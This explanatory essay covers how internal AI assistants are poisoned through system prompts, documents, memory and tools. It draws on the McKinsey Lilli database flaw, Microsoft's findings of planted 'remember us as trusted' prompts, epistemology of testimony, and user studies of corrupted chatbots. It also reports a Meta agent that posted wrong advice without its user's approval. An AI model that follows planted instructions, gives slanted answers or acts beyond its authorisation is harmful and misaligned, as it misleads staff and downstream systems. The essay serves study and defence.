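# How false answers from a poisoned internal AI assistant spread through the trust of people and other AI agents

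## What does it mean to poison a trusted internal assistant?

An internal assistant is an AI system that an organisation runs for its own staff and software. Employees ask it questions in ordinary language, and it answers from the organisation's reports, policies and records. Other AI systems, called downstream agents, may also take its output as input and act on it or pass it on. A well-known internal assistant is Lilli, which belongs to the consultancy McKinsey. Fortune (2025) reported that McKinsey's consultants increasingly use Lilli to draft proposals and slides, work that junior employees typically did. Consultants may also use public chatbots such as ChatGPT, but they may enter confidential client data only into Lilli.

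To poison an assistant is to deliberately corrupt its instructions, documents, memory or model so that it gives false or slanted answers. The harm can spread beyond the person who asked, because people copy answers into memos, and software copies them into databases and automated decisions. Each reuse can make a claim look better supported, even though nobody has checked it.

### How an assistant builds an answer

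Suppose an analyst at a manufacturer asks the company's assistant whether a brake parts supplier passed its latest safety audit. The assistant uses a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model alone is little use here, because its training text is unlikely to have included the audit.

The model receives the operator's system prompt before the analyst's question. This prompt contains standing instructions on whom the assistant serves, what it should refuse and how it should cite its sources. Users do not normally see it.

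The facts come from retrieval, which means fetching stored documents and giving them to the model to answer from. Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's technology chief, described Lilli's version of this to The Stack in early 2025. McKinsey had converted its documents into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for passages with similar meanings. When a consultant asks a question, a search by meaning and keyword finds candidate passages, a second program re-ranks them, and a filter checks the best ones for relevance. The model then writes an answer from the remaining passages and cites its sources. In the manufacturer's case, with luck, one of those passages comes from the inspector's report.

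Many assistants also have a memory. Microsoft's security researchers wrote in February 2026 that current assistants save a user's preferences, details of past projects and explicit instructions, and carry them into later conversations. Some organisations also give their agents a shared memory that several agents or sessions write to and read from. Finally, assistants can have tools that let the model look up a purchase record, run a calculation or post a message.

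The analyst sees none of this machinery, only a paragraph of text and perhaps a citation.

### What corruption changes in each part

Corrupting the model itself means tampering with the text that its developers train it on. CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026), a feature on poisoning inside companies, reports that researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that as few as 250 malicious documents could do this to models of any size. However, Hackaday's *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM* (2025) notes that the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that the planted behaviour was producing gibberish whenever a trigger word appeared. Gibberish is easy to notice. Hackaday asked whether lies would be harder to plant, and the experiment did not settle that question.

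Most organisations connect an existing model to their own files rather than build one from scratch, so the prompt, the documents and the memory are the easiest parts for an attacker to reach. Chris Cochran of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO Online that he prefers the term "context poisoning" because the danger arises wherever a model takes in information.

A corrupted system prompt has the widest reach, because it could make the assistant play down failed audits for every user at once without any document being altered. An analyst who opened the cited audit report would still find the true result, though, and might notice the mismatch. A corrupted document affects only the questions for which the search retrieves it, but the assistant then cites a source that contains the falsehood, so a careful analyst who checks the citation will be reassured.

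A poisoned memory can produce a false answer long after the attack. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* described a threat model, published by the security company Forcepoint in August 2026, in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a durable "fact" and retrieves it weeks later during unrelated work. By then, few users would connect the answer with the page. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, was still reporting researchers' warnings about this kind of attack in November. Tools can also introduce errors. If the supplier register that the assistant consults contains a false entry, a model that reads the entry correctly will pass the error on.

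### Hallucination, old documents and theft

A wrong answer does not prove that an assistant has been poisoned, because language models also hallucinate, producing fluent false statements that no source supports and nobody intended. In March 2026, as The Information first reported, a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours engineers could see company and user data that they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, and a spokesperson told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" (*A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta*, 2026).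 Futurism's *Panic Stations* attributed the episode to "a mix of AI hallucination and a game of telephone", and none of these accounts reports tampering.

Outdated documents can mislead a model that is working as designed. In the same month, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal Amazon document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference was gone by the time of the meeting. Amazon disputed the coverage and said that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed the scale of the damage on systems that let one user's error spread too far.

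Gary McGraw, who founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, calls that sort of thing pollution. He told CSO Online that the difference between pollution and poisoning "is simply intent", a distinction worth keeping. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at SANS, thinks pollution is the larger problem for most companies today because they feed their assistants from old folders, superseded drafts and databases that contradict one another.

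Accidental errors can occur anywhere, and many do little harm or get noticed. An attacker can choose a question that matters, make the false answer sound routine, and plant it in several documents that agree with one another. But someone reading a memo can't tell whether a false audit result in it was hallucinated or planted. The incidents at Meta and Amazon are therefore fair evidence of how staff act on bad advice from a machine, but not of what attackers can achieve.

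Poisoning an assistant changes its answers and may not involve taking any data, whereas theft copies data and leaves the answers unchanged. The same security flaw can allow either. Sam Peters of IO, a company that sells compliance software, described poisoning to TechInformed: "Instead of stealing and leaking data, the goal is to pollute it."

### The Lilli case

This happened, or nearly happened, at McKinsey, which launched its assistant Lilli in 2023. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that Lilli was built for more than 43,000 employees, that over 70 per cent of them had adopted it, and that it handled more than 500,000 prompts a month. (The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* gives 43,000 as the number of users.) On 28 February 2026, an AI agent built by CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, found a database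 flaw in Lilli. By CodeWall's account, the agent could read and change the entire production database within two hours.

CodeWall reported that 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files were exposed. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), by Jon Iwry, warns that such numbers can distract from something equally serious, the system prompts. These prompts governed how Lilli answered, how it cited sources and what it refused, and they were stored in the same database that the agent could write to. CodeWall counted 95 configurations, including both system prompts and model settings, across 12 types of model. Commentators, including Iwry, shortened this to "95 writable system prompts". CodeWall wrote that an attacker "could have rewritten those prompts", but did not report that it or anyone else had done so.

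CodeWall told McKinsey about the vulnerability on 1 March, McKinsey fixed it the next day, and CodeWall published on 9 March. Two days later, in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. The firm also said that its investigation, with help from an outside forensics company, "identified no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by the researcher or any other unauthorised party, but it did not mention prompts.

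CodeWall's account warrants some caution because the case doubles as an advertisement for its product. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, the security analyst Edward Kiledjian (2026) judged the flaw credible but the claimed scope only partly evidenced. He argued that CodeWall failed to distinguish between what its agent could have reached, what it opened and what it took away. He also thought CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail" was too absolute, because that depends on what the owner of the database records. Lilli had been running for more than two years, and if McKinsey kept good logs, it can find out whether anybody altered a prompt in that time. Iwry recommends that firms ask this question after a breach, and McKinsey has not published an answer.

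*Incident 1412* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records unauthorised access but no altered advice. An attacker could have used Lilli to poison a large consultancy's advice, but there is no sign that anyone did. CodeWall also claimed that consultants would have trusted the altered output "because it came from their own internal tool". It did not test this prediction, but experiments on users of compromised chatbots can.

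### Recommendations planted in memory

The better evidence of people actually trying to slant an assistant's answers comes from companies promoting themselves. Microsoft's researchers found companies putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a request for a summary, but the request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, the researchers identified 50 distinct prompts of this type from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All of the companies, including one that sold security products, were real businesses rather than criminal gangs.

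These are counts of attempts, and their effect varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had earlier reported in its own Copilot. Microsoft did not trace any decision to a planted memory. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier weeks after clicking such a button is invented. The companies also did not target any one organisation's internal assistant, since the instruction went to whichever assistant the visitor used.

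Most of the companies' prompts that Microsoft reproduced ask the assistant to treat the company as an authority whenever a certain subject comes up, and contain no false statement about a product. Microsoft points out that an assistant that has learned to rely on a company's site may give the same weight to comments that strangers post there.

### Has a poisoned internal assistant misled anyone?

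As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a poisoned internal assistant misleading an organisation's staff. CSO Online found very few confirmed examples of large-scale poisoning in companies. Lee told the publication that most were demonstrations, and Patrick Fussell of IBM's X-Force security team said that the worry was stronger in academic studies than in reports of real incidents. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike described the closest thing to a counterexample, a malicious script his colleagues had caught that contained a line telling AI systems there was nothing to see. The script's author evidently hoped that an analyst would paste it into an assistant and believe the reply, but Meyers did not say that any analyst had done so.

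However, TechInformed reports that a survey by IO found 26 per cent of organisations in the UK and US had fallen victim to AI data poisoning in the past year. The coverage names no victim, IO sells products against such risks, and respondents probably could not always tell poisoned data from bad data.

The lack of cases is hard to interpret. A poisoned assistant raises no alarm, and Meyers thinks most organisations would detect the resulting problems without finding their common source. But security companies have a commercial incentive to publicise a real case, and CodeWall was quick to publicise even an opportunity for poisoning. It seems safest to say that poisoned advice has been shown to be possible, but nobody knows how often it happens.

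### The supplier that failed its audit

We have no real case to follow from start to finish, so this example is invented. A manufacturer's supplier failed its safety audit. The inspector found faults in its brake parts and withheld the certificate. Someone has poisoned the manufacturer's assistant, and it does not much matter which part they corrupted. When an analyst asks about the audit, the assistant answers that the supplier passed.

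The analyst states the result as fact in a memo comparing three suppliers, without citing its source. A purchasing agent, a downstream agent authorized to place routine orders, reads the memo. Company rules require a passed audit, and the memo lists one, so the agent orders the parts.

Meanwhile, the company's software indexes the memo, along with every other new document, in the store that the assistant searches. A month later, a factory manager asks the assistant about the same supplier. The assistant retrieves the memo and again answers that the supplier passed, this time citing a document by a named colleague. McGraw calls this kind of loop "recursive pollution".

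Anyone who checked the claim now would find it in the analyst's memo, the justification for the order and the assistant's latest answer. All three come from one corrupted reply, and nobody along the way has opened the inspector's report. Even if engineers had found and repaired the original fault the day after the analyst asked, the factory manager might still have received the false answer.

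## What entitles people to believe what an assistant tells them?

The analyst in the supplier example asked a source that her company provides, received a clear answer and believed it, as people ordinarily do. In philosophy, testimony is any spoken or written telling from which a hearer may form a belief. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about what makes it reasonable to believe testimony. The answer affects where a company should look for the fault when a false audit result gets into a memo. Better habits might have helped if the analyst believed too easily, but they would not have helped if she did everything anyone could ask.

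Whether a person is justified in a belief, whether she knows it to be true and whether she is to blame for holding it are separate questions. She can be justified in believing something she does not know, and she can be free of blame for a belief that turns out to be poorly grounded.

### Reasons to trust, or trust by default

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists think a hearer is justified in believing a claim only if she has positive reasons to think the source reliable. Those reasons must ultimately rest on her own perception, memory and inference rather than on more testimony. She must also have no undefeated defeater. A defeater is a reason that removes the justification her belief would otherwise have, such as evidence that the speaker was joking.

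The position goes back to David Hume. Its best-known modern defender is Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, whose basic case runs roughly like this:

1. People often say false things, because they lie or because they are honestly mistaken.
2. If a significant share of a group lacks some feature, it is irrational to assume that a member has the feature just because it belongs to the group.
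3. So it is irrational to assume that a statement is true just because somebody made it. The hearer has to assess the speaker.

The main objection is that hearers seldom have enough evidence to do this. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel knows almost nothing about him, yet she seems justified in believing his directions. Small children seem justified in believing their parents, though they have had no time to check whether their parents are usually right.

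Fricker replies that a hearer needs grounds only for trusting this speaker on this occasion. She agrees that trying to prove that people in general tell the truth would be hopeless. The hearer may start by presuming that the speaker is sincere and, on everyday matters such as where people work or what they had for breakfast, competent. But the hearer must keep monitoring the speaker for signs of trouble. This account deals fairly well with the traveller, but less well with research in social psychology, which suggests that people are poor at telling when a statement is false. If so, monitoring may add little to plain trust.

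Audit results are a specialised subject, and Fricker holds that on such subjects a hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. The analyst has some of this knowledge if she has checked a few dozen of the assistant's earlier answers against their source documents and found that they matched. If she trusts the assistant because management announced that it was reliable, she is relying only on more testimony, and a strict reductionist would say that she is not justified.

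Non-reductionists, including Thomas Reid, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge, would let her off more lightly. They hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has a defeater. Fricker sets out one of their central arguments in order to attack it:

1. People often gain knowledge by being told things.
2. Hearers cannot, in general, independently confirm that a given speaker is trustworthy.
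3. So people can gain this knowledge only if hearers may trust speakers without confirmation.
4. So hearers may trust speakers without confirmation.

Fricker accepts that people learn from testimony, but she thinks hearers can often confirm that a speaker is trustworthy in the modest sense she requires. Reid instead compared testimony with perception. He thought humans naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when they should not believe it.

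Burge's more ambitious argument, as Graham (2016) reconstructs it in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, is that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and a rational source is a sign of truth, so an intelligible statement deserves belief unless there is a stronger reason against it. One objection is that rational people lie when it suits them. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of personal interest, so a liar is not fully rational. Graham accepts default trust but doubts this argument for it, because something can have a function without performing it reliably. For example, most of the alarms raised by a rabbit's danger-detection system may be false.

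The standard objection to all these views is that they permit gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone finding a notebook dropped by aliens, written in what looks like English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report but no reason to accept it either, and believing it seems foolish. Some non-reductionists reply that a hearer must also watch for defeaters, which are reasons not to believe what they are told. This helps but concedes a good deal. Fricker argues that a duty to watch constantly for defeaters is hardly different from a duty to assess the speaker.

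The two camps may well agree that an analyst with long experience of a good assistant is justified in believing it. They disagree about a new employee on her first morning, who has no experience of the assistant. She needs the default right, and it is doubtful that this right covers her assistant. Burge did extend it to some computers, such as the one running the program that Appel and Haken used in 1977 to check the 1,834 cases on which their proof of the Four Colour Theorem depended. He did so because the program carried out their own reasoning in steps that they understood. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, argue that nobody understands the steps inside a large language model in that way, so a good track record can support its outputs but the default right cannot. They are writing about mathematics, where the standard is unusually high. Still,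 if they are right, the new employee has to rely on what her colleagues tell her about their experience with the assistant, which is also testimony.

### Is an assistant's answer testimony?

Most theories of testimony deny that a machine can testify. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind this denial: a testifier must have intentions, be open to judgement as a rational and responsible agent, and be something people can trust rather than merely rely on. Even Lackey restricts testimony to persons, though her definition counts a communication as testimony if a hearer reasonably takes it to convey information.

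Whether an assistant's answers count as "testimony" may make little difference to whether people are entitled to believe them. Freiman describes Fricker's example of recorded train announcements, which she calls "fake testimony". A passenger who learns that no live person is speaking still has grounds for believing the departure time. Similarly, *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that present language models cannot make assertions, but leaves open whether hearers may believe testimony by default.

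Philosophers who hold an assurance view, such as Edward Hinchman and Richard Moran, think that a speaker who tells someone something invites her to trust him and guarantees that it is true. This guarantee helps to justify her belief without being evidence. An assistant seems unable to give one. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that only something subject to sanctions can make assertions. Language models tuned for correctness may produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, but nobody can hold the models to account for a falsehood.

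Perhaps the company gives the guarantee instead. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that a business should not be able to choose which of its chatbot's statements to honour. That is a sensible rule for customers, but it does not quite establish the guarantee that the assurance view requires. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (Löhr, 2025) contends that naming the owner as a stand-in leaves a gap, because the commitments people make in speech are between one speaker and another. The company may have promised its staff a good tool, but nobody there had seen the answer about the brake supplier's audit or vouched for it to the analyst.

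So if assurance is what justifies belief, the analyst's belief isn't justified. Lackey has a good objection to that premise. Suppose a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and a stranger called Evelyn overhears. Your friend gave an assurance only to you, but if you and Evelyn know the same things about the friend, her belief looks exactly as reasonable as yours. The analyst is in Evelyn's position. She lacks somebody to complain to, and perhaps also a source with something to lose. Drawing on Paul Faulkner, Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) stress in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* that people who mislead others risk their reputations, which gives them a motive for honesty. A language model has no such motive, although the engineers who maintain it may.

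The alternative is to treat the answer as evidence, like a thermometer reading. Believing it is then reasonable if the assistant is reliable and the user has grounds for thinking so. This fits the analyst's situation better, but the comparison has limits. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues point out in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that users can question a chatbot, unlike a thermometer, and challenge its premises, and that this fluent exchange can lead them to trust its outputs more than they should. A thermometer also measures only one thing, so a few checks reveal a lot about its reliability, whereas an assistant's correct answer about holiday allowances is very weak evidence of how it handles safety audits.

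Poisoning further weakens the comparison with an instrument. Álvarez and Espinosa discuss Bernard Williams's argument that a machine cannot be insincere, because if it outputs something other than what its internal state calls for, it has broken down. But an assistant that accurately summarises a forged audit report has not broken down. The insincere party is the forger, whom the analyst never meets. If she checks only whether the assistant is working, she can correctly conclude that it is and still believe the forger's lie.

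*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, proposes modeling AI systems as human testifiers without claiming that they are. It may be best to follow this approach, which keeps arguments about human speakers usable as long as each is checked against how an assistant produces its answers.

### Can a source pass on what it does not know?

Many philosophers have held that a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker has that knowledge. If they are right, and language models know nothing, then nobody has ever gained knowledge from a language model's testimony, even when the model wasn't poisoned.

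Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist schoolteacher. She has read the relevant textbooks, and she tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe this, so she does not know it. Her pupils believe her, and they seem to come to know it.

If Stella can do this, an assistant's lack of beliefs doesn't prevent it from doing the same. A defender of transmission might answer that the biologists behind the textbooks had the knowledge and Stella merely passed it on. That answer works equally well for an assistant. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models lack reflective justification for their output but can reliably transmit information whose basis people established beforehand. At the manufacturer, the inspector established that basis. When the assistant retrieves the genuine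 report and summarises it accurately, an employee who reads the summary can know the result. When poisoning succeeds, the summary no longer reflects the inspector's findings, but it looks the same.

Stella's pupils would be much worse off if somebody had tampered with her textbooks.

The analyst does not know that the supplier passed, because it failed and knowledge requires truth. Now suppose that the attacker made the assistant report a pass for every supplier, and that a second analyst asks about one that did pass. Her belief is true, and it comes from a source that has served her well. Sanford Goldberg describes a parallel case. Wilma knows that her friend Fred is highly reliable, and he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. This one time, Fred is making it up, but Barney happened to be there. Wilma does not seem to know where Barney was, even though she cannot tell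 this from an ordinary day when Fred speaks from knowledge. The second analyst does not know that her supplier passed either, because the assistant would have given her the same answer if the supplier had failed.

Philosophers disagree about whether the two analysts are justified. Goldberg concludes from Wilma's case that justification depends partly on how the speaker came to make the statement, and by that standard neither analyst is justified. Graham explains that Burge would be more generous, because on Burge's account a hearer keeps her entitlement when a normally reliable source lies on one occasion, and even when she has unknowingly left normal conditions, provided that her own faculties are working properly and she has no reason to suspect anything. That describes poisoning fairly well, if the entitlement covers sources like an assistant. A reductionist would also call both analysts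 justified if they had checked enough earlier answers for themselves.

Part of this disagreement is about what "justified" should mean. Burge's verdict seems right if it means that a person handled the reasons available to her well, and Goldberg's seems right if it means that her belief was properly connected to the facts. A company investigating the memo has reason to check both, since an analyst who reasoned well can still have put a worthless sentence into its files.

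### Why the analyst saw no reason to doubt

Both camps rely heavily on defeaters, which are reasons to doubt what one is told, and poisoning leaves few that the analyst can see. Fricker thinks that speakers often reveal their insincerity through their manner, but the assistant's prose reads the same whether the document behind it is genuine or forged. A reported audit pass doesn't look suspicious either, because passing is routine. If the attacker has corrupted only the answers about one supplier, every test on another subject will turn out well and give the analyst more reason to trust the assistant. She may have heard a rumour about the factory. But on the preemption view, an authority's word replaces the hearer's own reasons, so she would have to disregard even the rumour if she were right to treat the assistant as an authority.

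She did have one general reason for caution, which is that language models make mistakes, and most people who use them at work know it. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) observes that organisations are adopting these models despite growing evidence that their recommendations can be unreliable. Fricker distinguishes strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from circumstances that merely make it unsafe to presume trustworthiness. The known tendency of language models to hallucinate is the second kind. It is a reason to look further before relying on an answer, but it does not show that any particular answer is false.

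The analyst could have looked further by opening the inspector's report, which would have taken a minute or two, but she didn't. Fricker says the hearer's main task is to explain why the speaker made this statement on this occasion. With an assistant, the nearest thing to an explanation is the passage it retrieved. Fricker adds that people are less ready to accept a claim unchecked when a lot depends on it, as it does with brakes.

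That makes her somewhat to blame for not opening the report, though not for being deceived. Opening it would have exposed the false answer if the assistant's system prompt had been corrupted, but not if the report itself had been forged. She could not have known which had happened, so skipping the check was equally careless either way. An analyst who did open a convincing forgery would be hard to criticise, unless the company expected its staff to phone inspectors to confirm their reports.

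### When the reader relies on the analyst

Now suppose a manager reads the memo without consulting the assistant, and perhaps without knowing that it was involved. He relies on the analyst, who has worked with him for years and is usually right. By Fricker's standards, he may have better reasons for trust than she had, since he can judge a colleague's competence and honesty more easily than she can judge a language model's. He also has what the assurance view requires, because a person who can be questioned and reprimanded has told him that the supplier passed, though her memo adds no evidence for that claim.

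Philosophers who hold an inheritance view, including David Owens and, on most readings, Burge, would call this improvement an illusion. They think a hearer's belief rests on whatever justifies the speaker's belief. The analyst's belief rests on one answer from a corrupted assistant, so on this view the manager's does too, however much he respects her.

Lackey also has a counterexample here. An eye doctor wrongly tells Persia that his drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and later tells a friend about it. Persia is not justified in believing her eyes, given what the doctor said, but her friend has heard nothing about the drops and seems justified in believing her. If so, a hearer can be better justified than the speaker, and the inheritance view is false as it stands.

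The same case shows how a warning can get lost. If the IT department had told the analyst that the assistant was giving strange answers and she wrote the memo anyway, she would have a defeater, but the manager would read a confident sentence with no hint of trouble. Fred came to no harm because Persia's eyes were working, whereas the manager would be relying on an assistant that really was faulty. Even without a specific warning, the manager has no cue to apply the ordinary doubt about language models, because the memo doesn't say that the result came from one. He might have opened the inspector's report if it had. *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2026) addresses this kind of damage, in which trust suffers because people can no longer audit the chain of inferences behind a claim.

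For this reason, the analyst's more serious mistake was probably stating the assistant's answer as fact in her memo. Believing it put her own opinion at risk, but she then vouched for it to people who had no way of knowing how little she had checked. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model takes on no responsibility as a speaker, but that review and correction can begin when a person or institution takes up its output. The analyst could have reviewed the answer when she wrote the memo, but she did not.

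These theories are harder to apply to the purchasing agent that placed the order. It may have no beliefs to justify, and blaming it would achieve nothing. The question of entitlement applies instead to whoever decided that an unsourced line in a memo would satisfy the company's rule about passed audits.

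## Do people notice when a trusted assistant gives false advice?

CodeWall predicted that McKinsey's consultants would have trusted altered answers because they came from the firm's own tool. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) tested a similar situation in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*. They gave people a company chatbot and secretly replaced it with a corrupted one partway through. Some participants never noticed that the advice had become bad, while others noticed but followed it anyway.

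### Setting up a work laptop

The researchers recruited 15 people who knew Windows but did not work in security. Each participant played a new employee whose company had sent an unconfigured laptop and a chatbot trained to give security advice. The five tasks were to choose a password, configure the firewall, set up antivirus software, decide whether to encrypt the drive, and choose how soon the screen should lock. Participants did the tasks on a working copy of Windows and believed the study was about how useful the chatbot was.

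The chatbot gave generally sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers switched to a version they had trained to give bad advice and justify it. For example, it recommended passwords of three or four characters on the grounds that long ones were out of date. The order of the tasks varied, so six people received bad advice on each task.

Eight participants followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none. Lit and colleagues also report that participants completed 16 of the 30 corrupted tasks using the bad advice. These counts are hard to reconcile, because the eight who followed everything would account for all 16 tasks by themselves. Perhaps the second count leaves out tasks that people did not finish. On either count, the bad advice succeeded about half the time or more, and nobody reported suspecting that the researchers had tampered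 with the chatbot.

People most often doubted the advice about screen locks and encryption. Five of the six who were advised to turn off the screen lock, or to set the longest possible delay, distrusted the chatbot on that task. They did not need technical knowledge to see that an unlocked laptop is a risk. Four of the six who received bad antivirus advice trusted it. The chatbot had told them to run several antivirus programs at once, so that one could catch what another missed. This resembles sensible advice about having more than one line of defence, and one participant called it "a smart move". Another rejected it because it contradicted what she had learned.

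Participants also judged the chatbot by whether buttons and menus were where it said they would be, which had little to do with its advice. The researchers had trained the corrupted version to give correct directions, which seems to have made its recommendations more believable. One participant lost all trust in the chatbot after trying to follow its firewall directions in the wrong program. If people judge other assistants the same way, a false audit result would be more convincing alongside the supplier's correct address and the right inspection date.

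### Following advice they doubted

Bad advice reduced trust in the chatbot. Lit and colleagues classified participants as distrusting it in 17 of 28 ratings after bad advice, compared with 8 of 42 after good advice. Several people who distrusted the chatbot still did what it recommended. One participant who had never configured a firewall followed the instructions despite having "little confidence in their correctness". Another complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its password advice, then followed it by making a password from a person's name and a pet's name.

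CodeWall's prediction has a little support. One participant wrote, "I trust it because I was told to use it", though they had noticed that the encryption advice was wrong. But another, commenting on the sound version, said she would not expect any chatbot to represent an employer's security policy accurately.

The study is too small to give a reliable rate. If eight of 15 people follow all the bad advice, the true share among similar people could plausibly be from about a quarter to nearly four-fifths. Participants had no internet access, colleague to ask or company policy to read. The written tasks also told them to act "based on the advice" of the chatbot, so some may have followed advice they thought was poor because that seemed to be the assignment. An employee at a real company would have more ways to check the advice, but might also feel some of the same pressure to get the laptop working.

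### Does experience teach people when to doubt an assistant?

Psychologists have long studied automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Early work concerned pilots and cockpit computers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people relied on algorithms too little in some later experiments and too much in others. Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. The participant with the firewall had little trust in the assistant but relied on it heavily.

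Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on whether people learn to rely less on an assistant that keeps getting things wrong. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a large language model told to argue for a particular answer, true or false. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

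The participants in the first three experiments were undergraduates. In the first two, the final question was one on which the participant had little confidence, about 20 per cent on average. In the third, it was the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, about 95 per cent, so the assistant always argued for a false answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

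| Experiment | Participant's confidence before the final conversation | Feedback | Switched after four correct answers from the assistant | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | Low | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | High, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | High, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Some people who are unsure of an answer would change it anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance falls from one half for someone with no confidence to zero for someone who is certain. This gives a baseline of about 40 per cent in the first experiment and about 3 per cent in the third.

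People who received feedback learned to rely less on the assistant that was always wrong, but the assistant's record made no detectable difference to people who received none. In the third experiment, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded 48 per cent of people and the helpful one 38 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Among participants who had seen the assistant give four correct answers out of four, 67 per cent then gave up a correct answer they had held with great confidence for a false one. In the first experiment, where people were less sure of themselves, an assistant with a perfect record argued for a false answer to 24 people and persuaded 96 per cent of them. These results should worry anyone who runs an internal assistant, because one poisoned on only one subject could also have a perfect record.

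People resisted some false answers. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback accepted 81 per cent of the true answers the assistant urged on them and 48 per cent of the false ones. But those who had resisted false answers were no more suspicious of the assistant at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

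Even people who did reach that conclusion often kept relying on the assistant. In the first experiment, participants rated the consistently wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability on average, yet 61 per cent switched to its final answer. They also could not tell why it was wrong, and thought it about equally likely that it had made mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them. An employee who catches a poisoned assistant in an error may therefore assume it hallucinated and never report it.

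### Confidence, and advice from other people

In all four experiments, people who were more confident at the start were harder to persuade. From the combined results, the researchers estimated that a language model would talk 82 per cent of people out of a right answer if they were 50 per cent confident in it, but 60 per cent if they were 90 per cent confident. Confidence made less difference to people whose answer was wrong. The model therefore gained almost no advantage from arguing for the truth with people who were unsure, but gained about 17 percentage points with people who were very confident.

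This is only somewhat reassuring, since people tend to ask an assistant about things they do not know. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. The researchers had chosen difficult questions, and about 45 per cent of the answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about physics or logic were no better at resisting persuasion, but those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat better.

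In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and gave some of them human advisers instead of language models. People agreed with the language models in 83 per cent of conversations and with the humans in 65 per cent. The gap was wider in the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record. When the adviser disagreed with them in that conversation, 83 per cent of people switched to a language model's answer and 50 per cent to a human's. People's reliance on the models thus started high and had little room to grow. A model's record still mattered on the final question, when 90 per cent of people switched to the answer of a model that had been right every time, compared with 55 per cent for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, which was not a significant difference.

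The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge. The researchers told them which answer to defend, often one they had thought wrong, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. A safety inspector explaining an audit would probably be more persuasive than these advisers, so the results don't show that employees trust an assistant more than an expert colleague.

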